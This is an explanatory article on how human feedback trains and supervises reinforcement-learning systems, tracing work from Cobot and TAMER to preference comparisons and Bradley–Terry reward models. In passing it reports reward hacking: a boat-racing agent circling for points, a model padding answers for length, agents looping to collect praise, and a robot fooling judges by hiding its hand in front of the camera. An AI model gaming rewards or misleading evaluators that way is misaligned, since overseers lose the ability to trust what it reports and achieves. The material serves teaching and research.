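# Human feedback in the training and oversight of learning systems

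## What is human feedback, and where does it enter a learning system?

Human feedback is any judgement, correction or reaction from a person that developers use to train or supervise a learning system. Examples include a paid worker choosing the better of two answers, a customer pressing the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's reply, and an operator hitting the stop switch on a robot arm. Many people know the phrase from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which means training a system on a reward learned from people's judgements. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) counts learning from human feedback among the key techniques behind the success of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot.

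### Learning from examples and learning from scores

A user might ask an assistant, a program that answers questions in writing, whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. A good reply depends on which tablets they take, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of the drugs that lower it, though the user would probably like to hear yes.

A developer could teach the assistant by example, which is called supervised learning. A pharmacist writes good replies to a few thousand such questions, and training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until it gives high probability to the words the pharmacist chose. This works for questions similar to the examples, and may work for somewhat different ones. But nobody evaluates the replies the assistant itself writes.

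Reinforcement learning runs on such verdicts. The system tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. The usual vocabulary appears in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on the subject. The learner is the agent and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent finds itself in some state and takes an action, after which it receives a number, the reward, and lands in a new state. For the assistant, the state is the conversation so far and the action is its next reply. The policy is the rule that picks a reply given the conversation, in practice a neural network that assigns a probability to each thing it might write. (One can also cut the steps finer and treat every single word as an action. The mathematics allows steps of any size.)

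The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can over the whole run, which may mean giving up some now for more later. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define the return of a run as the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average return, since the assistant's replies and the user's reactions vary.

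The value of γ can change which behaviour training favours, even when the medical facts and the rewards stay the same. Suppose the assistant can answer "yes, that's fine" straight away, which pleases the user, earns 0.5 and ends the exchange. Or it can ask which tablets the user takes, earning 0, and then give a correct answer that earns 1. With γ at 0.9, asking first has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so training will favour it over the quick yes. With γ at 0.4, asking first returns only 0.4, so training will favour the quick yes.

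### Why the reward is hard to write down

Somebody has to decide what earns reward. In chess this is easy, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw. Even there, *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns designers against rewarding the agent for capturing pieces, because it may find a way to capture pieces while losing the game. The reward should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it.

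The ibuprofen question has no clear test of success like checkmate in chess. A programmer could reward replies that mention a pharmacist and stay under a hundred words, but a useless reply could satisfy both rules.

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players try to finish quickly but earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the agent for its score, which they assumed was a good enough proxy for finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove round it in circles. Its boat caught fire and crashed into others, but it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. DeepMind (2020) later used the game to illustrate reward shaping, which means adding rewards along the way to make a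 task easier to learn. In CoastRunners, the extra rewards made circling the optimal behaviour, so the agent hadn't malfunctioned.

Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human evaluation might have prevented the circling. They didn't test this in the post, but it's plausible, since anyone watching can see that the boat isn't racing. Researchers still use the scenario. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes a simplified boat race in which an agent can earn reward by looping without ever completing a lap. "Reward hacking" means earning a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose, and human feedback doesn't eliminate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that learns to write long explanations because the learned reward associates length with quality.

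Kaufmann and colleagues give practical reasons against having a person reward each action directly. Somebody would have to score the agent at least once in every run, training would stall until each score arrived, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. In RLHF, people therefore judge only a sample of what the system does, and a reward model trained on those judgements predicts how they would score the rest.

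### The forms that feedback takes

People can give feedback in many ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and sorts the feedback in them along nine dimensions. Seven forms of feedback are enough for most purposes.

| Form | On the ibuprofen question | Cost to the person | Information for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
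| Demonstration | A pharmacist writes the reply | High: the person must be able to do the task well | A whole good answer, but no verdict on the system's own |
| Scalar rating | A labeller gives the reply 2 out of 5 | Low per item, though it's hard to keep the scale steady | How good one answer is, on that person's scale |
| Comparison | A labeller prefers reply A to reply B | Low, but the person has to read both | Which is better, without the reason or the margin |
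| Correction | A pharmacist rewrites the sentence that says yes | Fairly high: find the fault and know the remedy | Where the fault lies and what would be better |
| Veto | A reviewer blocks the reply | One click, but somebody has to be watching | That this was unacceptable, with no alternative |
| Written comment | "You should have asked which tablets" | A moment's thought and a sentence | A reason, which may apply to other answers too |
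| Implicit behaviour | The user rephrases the question and tries again | Nothing extra | A hint that could have several causes |

Most of these forms of feedback can be described in the same way. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) builds on an earlier formalism in which every piece of feedback is a choice that a person makes from a set of options. Someone who compares two replies chooses one of two, so the answer carries at most one bit of information. A rating on a five-point scale is one choice out of five, or at most about 2.3 bits. Someone who writes a demonstration chooses one text out of everything they could have written. The richer forms take more effort because the person has to search a larger set.

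Demonstrations have drawbacks even when the budget allows for them. Sometimes people can't produce them. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), which describes an interface for collecting several kinds of feedback, gives continuous control as a case where demonstrating may not be feasible. For example, many people who can tell that a robot is walking badly could not steer its joints themselves. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a system which learns only from demonstrations has difficulty outperforming the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they'd want from a machine. A demonstration may also be very different from anything the system currently does, whereas a rating or a comparison usually concerns something it has just done.

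Kaufmann and colleagues mostly favour comparison over rating. A rater who gives a reply 2 out of 5 is measuring it against an unspoken standard, often the quality of the system's recent output, which shifts as the system improves. In a comparison, the standard is the other reply, which the rater can see. But each comparison conveys little information. If reply A is both more accurate and longer than reply B, choosing A doesn't show which difference mattered. A reward model trained on many such pairs can credit the wrong feature, which may well be how reward models come to favour long answers.

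Corrections and comments raise a different problem because they are hard to turn into a number at all. A developer can treat the pharmacist's corrected reply as a demonstration, or as the winner of a comparison with the original. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the researchers who proposed the second interpretation never evaluated it. For comments, a crude method is to run a sentiment classifier over the text and record −1, 0 or +1. This reduces "You should have asked which tablets" to −1 and loses the useful part. By 2024 researchers were trying a better method, in which a language model reads the comment and rewrites the program code of the reward function to take account of it.

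In practice, developers combine these forms of feedback. They often start with demonstrations to bring the system to a reasonable level, then use comparisons to refine it. Vetoes are a supplement because they are rare and rule out an action without showing what the system should do instead.

### Feedback on purpose and in passing

Explicit feedback is a judgement that somebody gives on purpose, such as a rating or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a developer reads as a judgement, such as accepting an answer, editing it or trying again. For example, a user who rephrases a question about ibuprofen gives implicit feedback without trying to teach anyone anything.

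Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between explicit and implicit feedback. Metz and colleagues class natural language as implicit, because a program has to interpret it before it yields a value. Kaufmann and colleagues class it as explicit, because the speaker means it as feedback. They class emergency stops as implicit, because a person who hits the switch mainly wants to prevent something bad. Purpose seems the more useful criterion, because it affects what the signal is evidence of. A thumbs-down is meant as a complaint, but a user who asks the ibuprofen question again may have found the reply evasive, misspelt the drug's name, or received a correct no and hoped for a different answer. Implicit feedback is attractive because it is plentiful and takes no extra effort from the person.

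It also matters who gives the feedback. A paid labeller has to judge every answer the developer selects, while a user can choose whether to react and usually doesn't. Metz and colleagues point out that an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down tends to mark a very strong reaction, so developers shouldn't read it like an answer to a direct question. Suppose 1,000 users see the assistant's reply, 12 press thumbs-down and 4 press thumbs-up. It would be rash to conclude that three quarters of users dislike the reply, because the 984 who did nothing may have agreed with it or been indifferent. If 1,000 labellers all had to answer, developers would learn what proportion of labellers dislike the reply, but most of those labellers take no blood pressure tablets and none has to live with the results of the advice.

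Both users and labellers can give explicit or implicit feedback. Users give explicit feedback when they press a button and implicit feedback the rest of the time. Labellers mostly give explicit feedback, though Metz and colleagues note that the time a person takes to think can also indicate how much they know about the question.

### Training, evaluation and supervision

Retzlaff and colleagues divide the life of a reinforcement-learning system into development, learning, evaluation and deployment, and they find that people are involved in all four. They conclude that reinforcement learning always has a human in the loop, meaning that a person's input is a regular part of how the system learns or acts. This is a broad use of the phrase, because it includes development. In that phase people influence the system by defining the problem and writing any reward function, but there is no behaviour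 yet for them to react to. Feedback in the strict sense begins in the learning phase, and from then on it has three different uses.

In training, feedback changes the policy. In evaluation before release, it informs a decision about what to do next. According to Retzlaff and colleagues, domain experts judge at this stage whether the system is ready, needs more training, or needs a different definition of the problem. Supervision takes place while the system is in use, when a person's reaction can change what happens in the case at hand.

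A single thumbs-down can serve all three purposes. Suppose a developer gives a new version of the assistant to a small group of users before general release, and one of them presses thumbs-down on "yes, that's fine". For supervision, the product could pass the conversation to a pharmacist, who warns the user the same afternoon. For evaluation, the developer could count the thumbs-downs, find that the new version gets them on 3 percent of its replies against 2 percent for the old one, and hold back the release. For training, the developer could store the conversation with the reply marked as bad, so that the next round of training makes similar replies less likely. When users press the button, they can't tell which of these will happen, if any.

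Feedback used for training also becomes less reliable for evaluation. After an assistant is trained to reduce thumbs-downs, a fall in thumbs-downs is weak evidence that its answers have improved, because it could have reduced them by agreeing with users more often. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore advises developers to log measures of the real task separately from the training reward. For the ibuprofen question, somebody other than the pleased user, perhaps the pharmacist, has to check whether the answers are right.

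## How did people come into the loop of reinforcement learning?

If nobody can write down a good reward for a task, a person can watch the agent and supply the reward by hand. Between 2000 and 2017 researchers tried this with a chat program, a simulated cook, the game of Tetris and a small robot. Most of the early systems used an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm but replaced the programmed reward with the judgements of a trainer, the person who rewards or corrects the agent while it learns. But people don't give praise in the way those algorithms are designed for, and the later methods are mostly attempts to work out what a trainer means by "good".

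### An agent in a chat room

LambdaMOO is a text-only online world that Pavel Curtis founded at the research centre Xerox PARC in 1990. Its users type commands to walk between rooms, talk, and act out gestures such as hugging. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes Cobot, a program that connected to LambdaMOO like any other user and spent most of its time in the Living Room, a public space that usually held five to twenty people.

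Every few minutes Cobot chose one of nine actions. It could propose sport or politics as a topic, quote a line from a newspaper, remark on how quiet the room was, introduce two users to each other, start a "roll call" (a word game in which users join in by agreeing with a phrase), or stay silent. Anyone present could type "reward" or "punish", and the algorithm credited the signal to Cobot's latest action. It also counted a hug as a weak reward and a spank as a weak punishment, because users had already been hugging and spanking Cobot before it could learn.

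The researchers had Cobot learn separately from each user and then mix the policies of whoever was in the room. They expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and didn't want those people to determine Cobot's behaviour for everyone.

Between May and October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, so at least 94 percent of its actions drew no reaction. Of the 254 users, 218 reacted twenty times or fewer, while one person, User M, supplied 594 of the reactions, nearly a fifth. User M liked roll calls, and the policy that Cobot learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99. User S gave 69 reactions and preferred remarks about the room, which Cobot learned to choose with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 if it had picked at random. For most other users, the learned policy stayed close to random because they had given Cobot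 so little feedback.

The average reward fell over the five months, so by the usual measure the experiment failed. *Cobot*, a second paper on the experiment by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, offers two explanations. One is that users got bored, as LambdaMOO's users often did with new things, though the researchers admit that this is difficult to quantify. The other is that satisfied users stopped bothering to react. There is better evidence for this, because Users M and S both gave less feedback over time even though Cobot was matching their tastes more and more closely.

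This causes a problem for an algorithm that treats praise as reward. If a satisfied user stops giving feedback, the algorithm records a reward of zero, which is lower than the reward the same action used to receive.

### Rewards for things not yet done

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) studied the trainers more closely. They asked people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot, to bake a cake in a virtual kitchen, using a mouse to send it rewards. Sophie ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each state. The algorithm treated every reward as feedback on Sophie's most recent action.

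The trainers did use it that way, but they also used rewards to steer what Sophie would do next. Suppose Sophie has just turned towards a bowl, and the trainer clicks "good" to encourage it to pick the bowl up. The algorithm credits the turn, so Sophie slightly raises its estimate of the value of turning towards bowls and learns nothing about picking them up. Thomaz and Breazeal changed Sophie so that trainers could give guidance as well as feedback, and in a second study the new version learned significantly better on several measures. In a later version, trainers had a separate button for encouragement and used the reward signal less often for that purpose. In another, a negative reward made Sophie undo its last action where it could, so that "bad" immediately affected its behaviour as well as its estimates.

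The study also found that trainers gave more positive than negative feedback overall and changed their reward strategy as they came to understand how the agent worked, according to *Sophie's Kitchen*, MIT Media Lab's summary of the project. Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, note that 69.8 percent of the study's rewards were positive, and that 16 of the 18 trainers gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. Knox and Stone found the same habit in their own data on people teaching Tetris and a driving task. Rewards outweighed punishments for 45 of the 46 trainers and equaled them for the other. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

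### Why praise can keep an agent from finishing

Generosity sounds harmless, but it can teach an agent never to finish its task. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor, five steps from a goal. The trainer gives it +1 for every step towards the goal and −0.5 for every step back, and the task ends when it arrives. Any person would understand what the trainer wants. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the return for walking straight to the goal is

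1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + 0.99⁴ ≈ 4.9

Now suppose the agent steps forward, steps back, and repeats this forever. Each pair of steps is worth 1 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, and each pair counts for 0.99² as much as the pair before it. The return is

0.505 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 25.4

An agent that maximises the return will therefore pace up and down the corridor. This behaviour follows correctly from the rewards, because arriving would end the praise and lower the return.

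To draw the agent to the goal, the trainer would have to offer a prize there bigger than about 24.6, which is what stepping back and forth is still worth when the agent is one step away. With γ at 1, where later rewards count in full, no finite prize is enough. Punishing each step back with a full −1 would work in this corridor, since the agent would then lose slightly by stepping back to collect the next +1. In a larger world, the trainer would have to make sure that no path leading back to its starting point earned more praise than blame, and people who lean towards praise are unlikely to manage that.

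A designer can also lower γ. One step from the goal, finishing is worth 1 and pacing is worth (γ − 0.5) ÷ (1 − γ²), so pacing is worth more than finishing only when γ is above about 0.82. With γ at 0, the agent considers only the next reward, so it finishes for +1 rather than stepping away for −0.5.

Knox and Stone call this the positive circuits problem. They also noticed that earlier designers had been moving away from it, without saying so, by choosing lower values of γ. Researchers rarely set γ below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward, but when people supplied it, the kitchen agent used 0.75 and Cobot 0.7. Another project used 0.99, but its agent acted every 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for only about 13 percent of its value.

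### TAMER and the case for ignoring the future

The most extreme of these systems was TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which sets γ to 0. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009) explain how it works in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*. The agent acts, and the trainer presses a key for good or bad. The program treats the key press as a label on the recent action and fits a model to predict the label each action would get in each state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted label. Because the model learns only from labelled examples, training is ordinary supervised learning. The model can also generalise to states the trainer hasn't seen, which is necessary in Tetris because the number of possible boards is enormous.

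People take time to react, so if an agent makes several decisions a second, the trainer's "good" arrives after the agent has moved on to other actions. TAMER therefore divides each signal among the last few actions according to how likely the trainer was to have meant each one.

Knox and colleagues defended looking only at the next reward on the grounds that a trainer's judgement may already take the future into account. In draughts, a programmed reward might be 0 until the end of the game, and the algorithm has to work out which of forty moves deserves the credit. A person, however, may call a move bad as soon as it is played because they can see that it will lose the game ten moves later. If a trainer's "good" already includes the consequences, adding up future "goods" counts those consequences twice. The researchers had not tested this conjecture, but looking only at the next reward also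 solves the problem in the corridor, where the agent simply takes the step the trainer would praise and walks to the goal.

TAMER learned quickly. Its Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game by their third game, while several other methods were still playing at random. One earlier learning system cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. But 66 was also TAMER's peak, while a genetic algorithm with no human help reached more than 586,000 lines a game after 3,000 games. Knox and colleagues expected something like this, because an agent that learns only from a person's feedback is limited by the information that person provides.

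Another drawback of the method is that a TAMER agent in the corridor learns which steps the trainer likes, but not that there is a goal. If somebody blocks the usual route, the trainer has to teach a new one. Knox and Stone later wrote that this kind of agent forces the trainer to micromanage.

### Can an agent learn from praise and still look ahead?

Knox and Stone (2014) tested the positive circuits problem in two ways. They first trained new agents on 19 reward models, using different values of γ. Each model was fitted to one person's feedback on Mountain Car, a task in which a simulated car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 of them did. The agents that failed collected more predicted praise than the ones that succeeded, and all five of the failed agents that the researchers watched were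 going in circles.

The weakness of this experiment is that the trainers had been teaching a TAMER agent. With an agent that looked ahead, they might have noticed the circling and changed their approach. So the researchers ran a second experiment in which people trained the agent live. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to teach a robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares. Each trainer got an agent with one of five values of γ. The agents replanned across the whole maze about forty times per step, so any failure probably came from the goal the agent was pursuing rather than from poor planning.

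Again, success fell as γ rose. Of the reward models that the 42 trainers produced, 35 contained at least one loop in which the agent would receive more praise than blame forever. Half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment also created such loops. Some trainers adapted. With γ at 0.99 or 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one with γ at 0.9 reported that only the punishment key seemed to have any effect. Adapting helped some of them.

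The researchers then sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the water, and the learning algorithm treated the whole session as one continuous task. In the corridor example, an agent that always walks forward would now collect +1 at every step, for a return of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100. Pacing would still return only 25.4, so the agent would walk to the goal again and again.

This also worked with live trainers. Success rates were similar for every γ below 1, and a γ of 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Knox and Stone describe this as the first time anyone had successfully used only a person's rewards to train an agent that looks far ahead.

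Looking ahead also brought the benefit that TAMER had given up. The researchers started agents that had learned the task from each of ten squares off the best route. With γ at 0.99, 18 of 19 agents reached the goal from all ten. When the researchers then blocked the best route near the goal, nine of the 19 found another way, compared with one of 14 when γ was 0.9 and none when it was lower. Some agents seem to have learned where the goal was, and not just which steps to take, although agents with different values of γ may also have seen different parts of the maze during training.

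However, a maze of 30 squares is small enough for a program to reconsider every square at every step. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly considered squares near the agent, as any planner must in a large world, the median agent took 250 steps instead of 70 to reach the goal for the first time. They suspect that praise was again the cause. Squares near the agent had collected some praise, but squares it had never visited still had a value of zero, so the agent stayed where it was.

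Another experiment added a pit that ended the run. In the version where the task stopped at the goal or the pit, the weaker planner was significantly more likely to succeed than the stronger one. Knox and Stone attributed this to the weaker planner being worse at finding the loops. If an agent has the wrong objective, making it better at pursuing that objective can make the result worse. For practical use, they recommended agents that ignore future reward, and they left agents that consider it to further research.

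### "Good" as a label, and "good" as an improvement

Cobot and the kitchen agent treated a trainer's "good" as reward, a quantity to accumulate. TAMER treated it as a numerical label on an action, so an action could be a little good or very good.

Policy shaping, a method from 2013, took the label literally. Each "right" or "wrong" is a piece of evidence about whether an action is the correct one. Suppose a trainer's labels are correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more "rights" than "wrongs". If the action was as likely as not to be correct beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct as

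Cᐞ ÷ (Cᐞ + (1 − C)ᐞ), where the raised ᐞ stands for the power Δ

With a trainer who is correct 80 percent of the time, three "rights" and one "wrong" make Δ equal to 2, and the probability is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 percent. If the trainer is only guessing, C is 0.5 and the formula gives 50 percent no matter how many labels the trainer provides. The agent can combine this probability with whatever it has learned from a programmed reward. It no longer gains by going in circles to collect praise, and silence does not change the estimate, so the method copes better with a trainer like User M who stops reacting once satisfied. In tests on simple versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, the method performed well when feedback was rare or inconsistent, although a simulated teacher provided the feedback.

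Both kinds of label rest on the assumption that a trainer judges an action the same way regardless of what the learner has been doing. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) set out to test this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They asked people on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green ones. After each step, the trainer moved a slider between −50 and 50, labelled with punishments such as scolding at one end and treats at the other.

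The researchers had scripted the dog's behavior. For the first two walks, one group of trainers saw a bad dog, which went straight across the green squares. Another saw an alright dog, which avoided the green but took a detour, and a third saw a good dog, which took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. The first step of that walk was identical in all three groups, and the researchers compared the feedback trainers gave for it.

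| The dog's first two walks | Mean feedback for the same step on the third walk |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

Trainers tended to reward the step if the dog had been bad before and punish it otherwise, so the label a trainer gives an action depends on what the trainer has come to expect.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that trainers' feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the learner would do on average under its present policy. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. For a dog that usually takes the bad route, the detour has an advantage of +6. For one that already takes the detour, the advantage is 0, and for one that has mastered the best route, it's −4. This matches how good animal trainers praise a clumsy first attempt that they would later correct, and stop rewarding a trick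 once the animal does it reliably. It would also explain the fading feedback in LambdaMOO, although tiredness or boredom could too.

The feedback didn't match the advantage exactly. If it had, trainers of the alright dog would have given about 0 for another detour, but they gave −18.3. This was lower than the feedback for the good dog, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Perhaps people lose patience with a learner that isn't improving. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the learner's recent behaviour, but weaker evidence that it follows the advantage formula.

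The researchers based an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this interpretation. Many reinforcement-learning programs have two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer replaces the critic. Positive feedback makes the recent action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely, in proportion to the size of the feedback. Without feedback, the policy doesn't change. The researchers show that if the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change would improve. In practice, a trainer can't see the policy and has to guess it from what the agent does.

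The researchers tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera images. One of them used a game controller to train it to do five things with a pink ball and an orange-topped cylinder, such as following the ball or driving back and forth between the two objects. Each behaviour took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that required building on earlier lessons. In the back-and-forth task, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball while learning about the cylinder, and the robot drifted off course. In the other task, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, then gave one large reward for the whole approach. TAMER can't learn from a reward like that because it credits only the last few actions.

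To show how the forgetting happens, the researchers taught a TAMER robot to stay still near the ball by rewarding it many times in quick succession, which produced a large combined score. They then taught it to drive forward near the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the score TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction until it was below the one for driving forward. In COACH, any reward for an action makes that action more likely.

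The experiment used one trainer, who knew how COACH worked, and the researchers designed the unlearning scenario to expose TAMER's weakness. It is still a clear example of what can go wrong when an algorithm takes a trainer's numbers at face value.

### From scores to comparisons

When a trainer's score depends on what they expected, they are comparing the behavior they see with one they imagine. A researcher can instead show the trainer two behaviors to compare. Two research groups independently began developing this approach, called preference-based reinforcement learning, in 2011, before policy shaping and COACH.

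Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, working in France, developed a method with robot swarms in mind. It is hard to write a reward that makes a swarm spread out sensibly, and a person can't demonstrate the behaviour by steering every robot at once, but they can watch two attempts and say which was better. In the group's method, the agent demonstrates a new policy and an expert says whether it beats the best one so far. The program uses these rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then chooses another promising one to demonstrate. In 2012 the researchers added a way to pick the most informative policy to show next, and a couple of dozen rankings were then enough to learn a competent policy for Mountain Car and for a simulated cancer treatment.

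The German group, which included Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier, also used cancer treatment as an example, and it illustrates the trouble with scores. An earlier simulation had rewarded a program for shrinking tumours and keeping the drugs' side effects low, and its designers had scored the patient's death at −60. There is no medical basis for that number, or for deciding how many points of tumour shrinkage should compensate for a small risk of death, yet a different number could have produced a different treatment. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and their colleagues replaced the numbers with comparisons. They ranked any course of treatment that the patient survives above one that the patient doesn't. Between two that the patient survives, the better one has both a smaller tumour and milder side effects, and if each is better in one respect, the program does not rank them. To improve its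 policy, the program tries different drug doses from the same starting point, compares the outcomes, and learns to rank the doses.

Comparisons avoid several problems trainers had with scores. A person comparing two finished attempts doesn't have to react within half a second, so there's no need to guess which action they meant. They also don't have to score consistently over an hour of training. Generosity matters less too, because a trainer who scores every step half a point too high adds 2.5 points to each of two five-step attempts, and the better one still ranks higher.

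The last advantage creates a problem for any agent that maximises a reward learned from comparisons. If the compared attempts are always the same length, the trainer's choices fit one reward function just as well as another that gives half a point more at every step. In a task that ends at a goal, that half point could be enough to make the agent pace in the corridor again. A designer has to set this constant some other way or make every run last equally long, much as Knox and Stone did when they sent the robot back to the start.

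These early studies used small problems and usually replaced the human judge with a program that had the right answer. No one knew whether real people could give enough comparisons to train a large neural network until 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues tried it.

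## How does a comparison between two outputs become a reward?

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train agents on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it. Their agents needed up to thousands of hours of practice, far too much for anyone to watch and score. So people compared pairs of short video clips, and a reward model, here a neural network, learned to predict which clip they would choose. The agent then practised using the reward model's scores as its reward. Developers later trained language models in much the same way, with written replies in place of clips.

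### Asking, fitting and acting

The method has three parts, which run at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to wait for human feedback. The agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. A program cuts pairs of clips from that play and sends them to a person to compare. Training then adjusts the reward model to fit the person's answers.

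Each clip lasted one or two seconds. The person could pick one, call a tie, or press "can't tell", in which case the researchers discarded the pair. Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair. Single frames would have been less efficient, because people needed a while to understand even the briefest view, and each comparison of clips gave the reward model more information.

The researchers trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and asked about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. In some tasks, this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

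The researchers also removed clues that could have revealed the goal. They blacked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped telling the agent when a game had ended. Every run then appeared equally long to the agent, so it also couldn't gain by delaying the end the way the agent in the corridor did.

### What a few thousand comparisons could teach

On eight simulated robot tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop to the right, agents trained on 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained on the programmed reward. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. The researchers also tested a simulated judge, a program that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Agents trained with the simulated judge matched or nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but not on Space Invaders or Breakout. Agents trained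 with human judges usually did about as well as those trained with the simulated judge, or slightly worse.

The human judges did better in two cases. In the driving game Enduro, the agent has to overtake other cars, and an agent that drives at random rarely does. People tended to choose clips in which the car was at least catching up, so the agent could start learning before it first overtook a car. For a four-legged robot, people were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this turned out to help it learn to move.

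The researchers then tried behaviours that had no programmed reward. They used 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach the hopping robot to do backflips and land upright. They used 800 to teach another robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach the Enduro car to keep level with the traffic. DeepMind (2017) reported that in some cases half an hour of feedback from a non-expert was enough.

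These results showed that the method could work with real people and large networks. They are weaker evidence of how well it works, because each result with human feedback came from a single run, and the researchers gave the feedback themselves for two of the eight robot tasks and all of the new behaviours.

In Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Pong, the researchers tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, from an agent that still played badly. The resulting reward model captured only part of the goal, and some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so they kept up the same rally indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes.

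OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it put its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the human judges into thinking it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help the judges perceive depth. More comparisons wouldn't have helped, because the judges were honestly reporting what they saw.

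Christiano and colleagues estimated that the labour for 5,000 Atari comparisons cost about $36, at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

### From choices to scores

A comparison tells the developer only which output won. To turn it into a reward, the method needs an assumption about how people choose, and Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a hidden score r and says that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the gap between their scores:

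P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. For a video clip, the score is the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. For a written reply, it is usually one number for the whole text. Developers often build a reward model for written replies by taking a language model that can already write them and adding a final layer that outputs a single number, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

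Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a reply that asks which blood pressure tablets the user takes, and 0.2 to "yes, that's fine". The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers the question is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73 percent. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

loss = −ln(the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice)

The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the labeller chooses the question, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the labeller chooses the quick yes. Training then raises the chosen output's score and lowers the other's. The size of the gradient on each score equals the probability the model had given to the rejected output, so it is 0.27 when the labeller makes the expected choice, the question, and 0.73 when the labeller makes the surprising one.

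Choices without any numbers attached can produce a scale. Suppose 73 of 100 labellers choose the question over the other reply. When the gap between the two rewards is 1, their choices push it up with a combined force of 73 × 0.27, and the other 27 choices push it down with an equal force of 27 × 0.73, so the gap settles there. If 90 chose the question, the gap would settle at about 2.2. The reward model therefore learns how much better one reply is from how often people choose it over the other.

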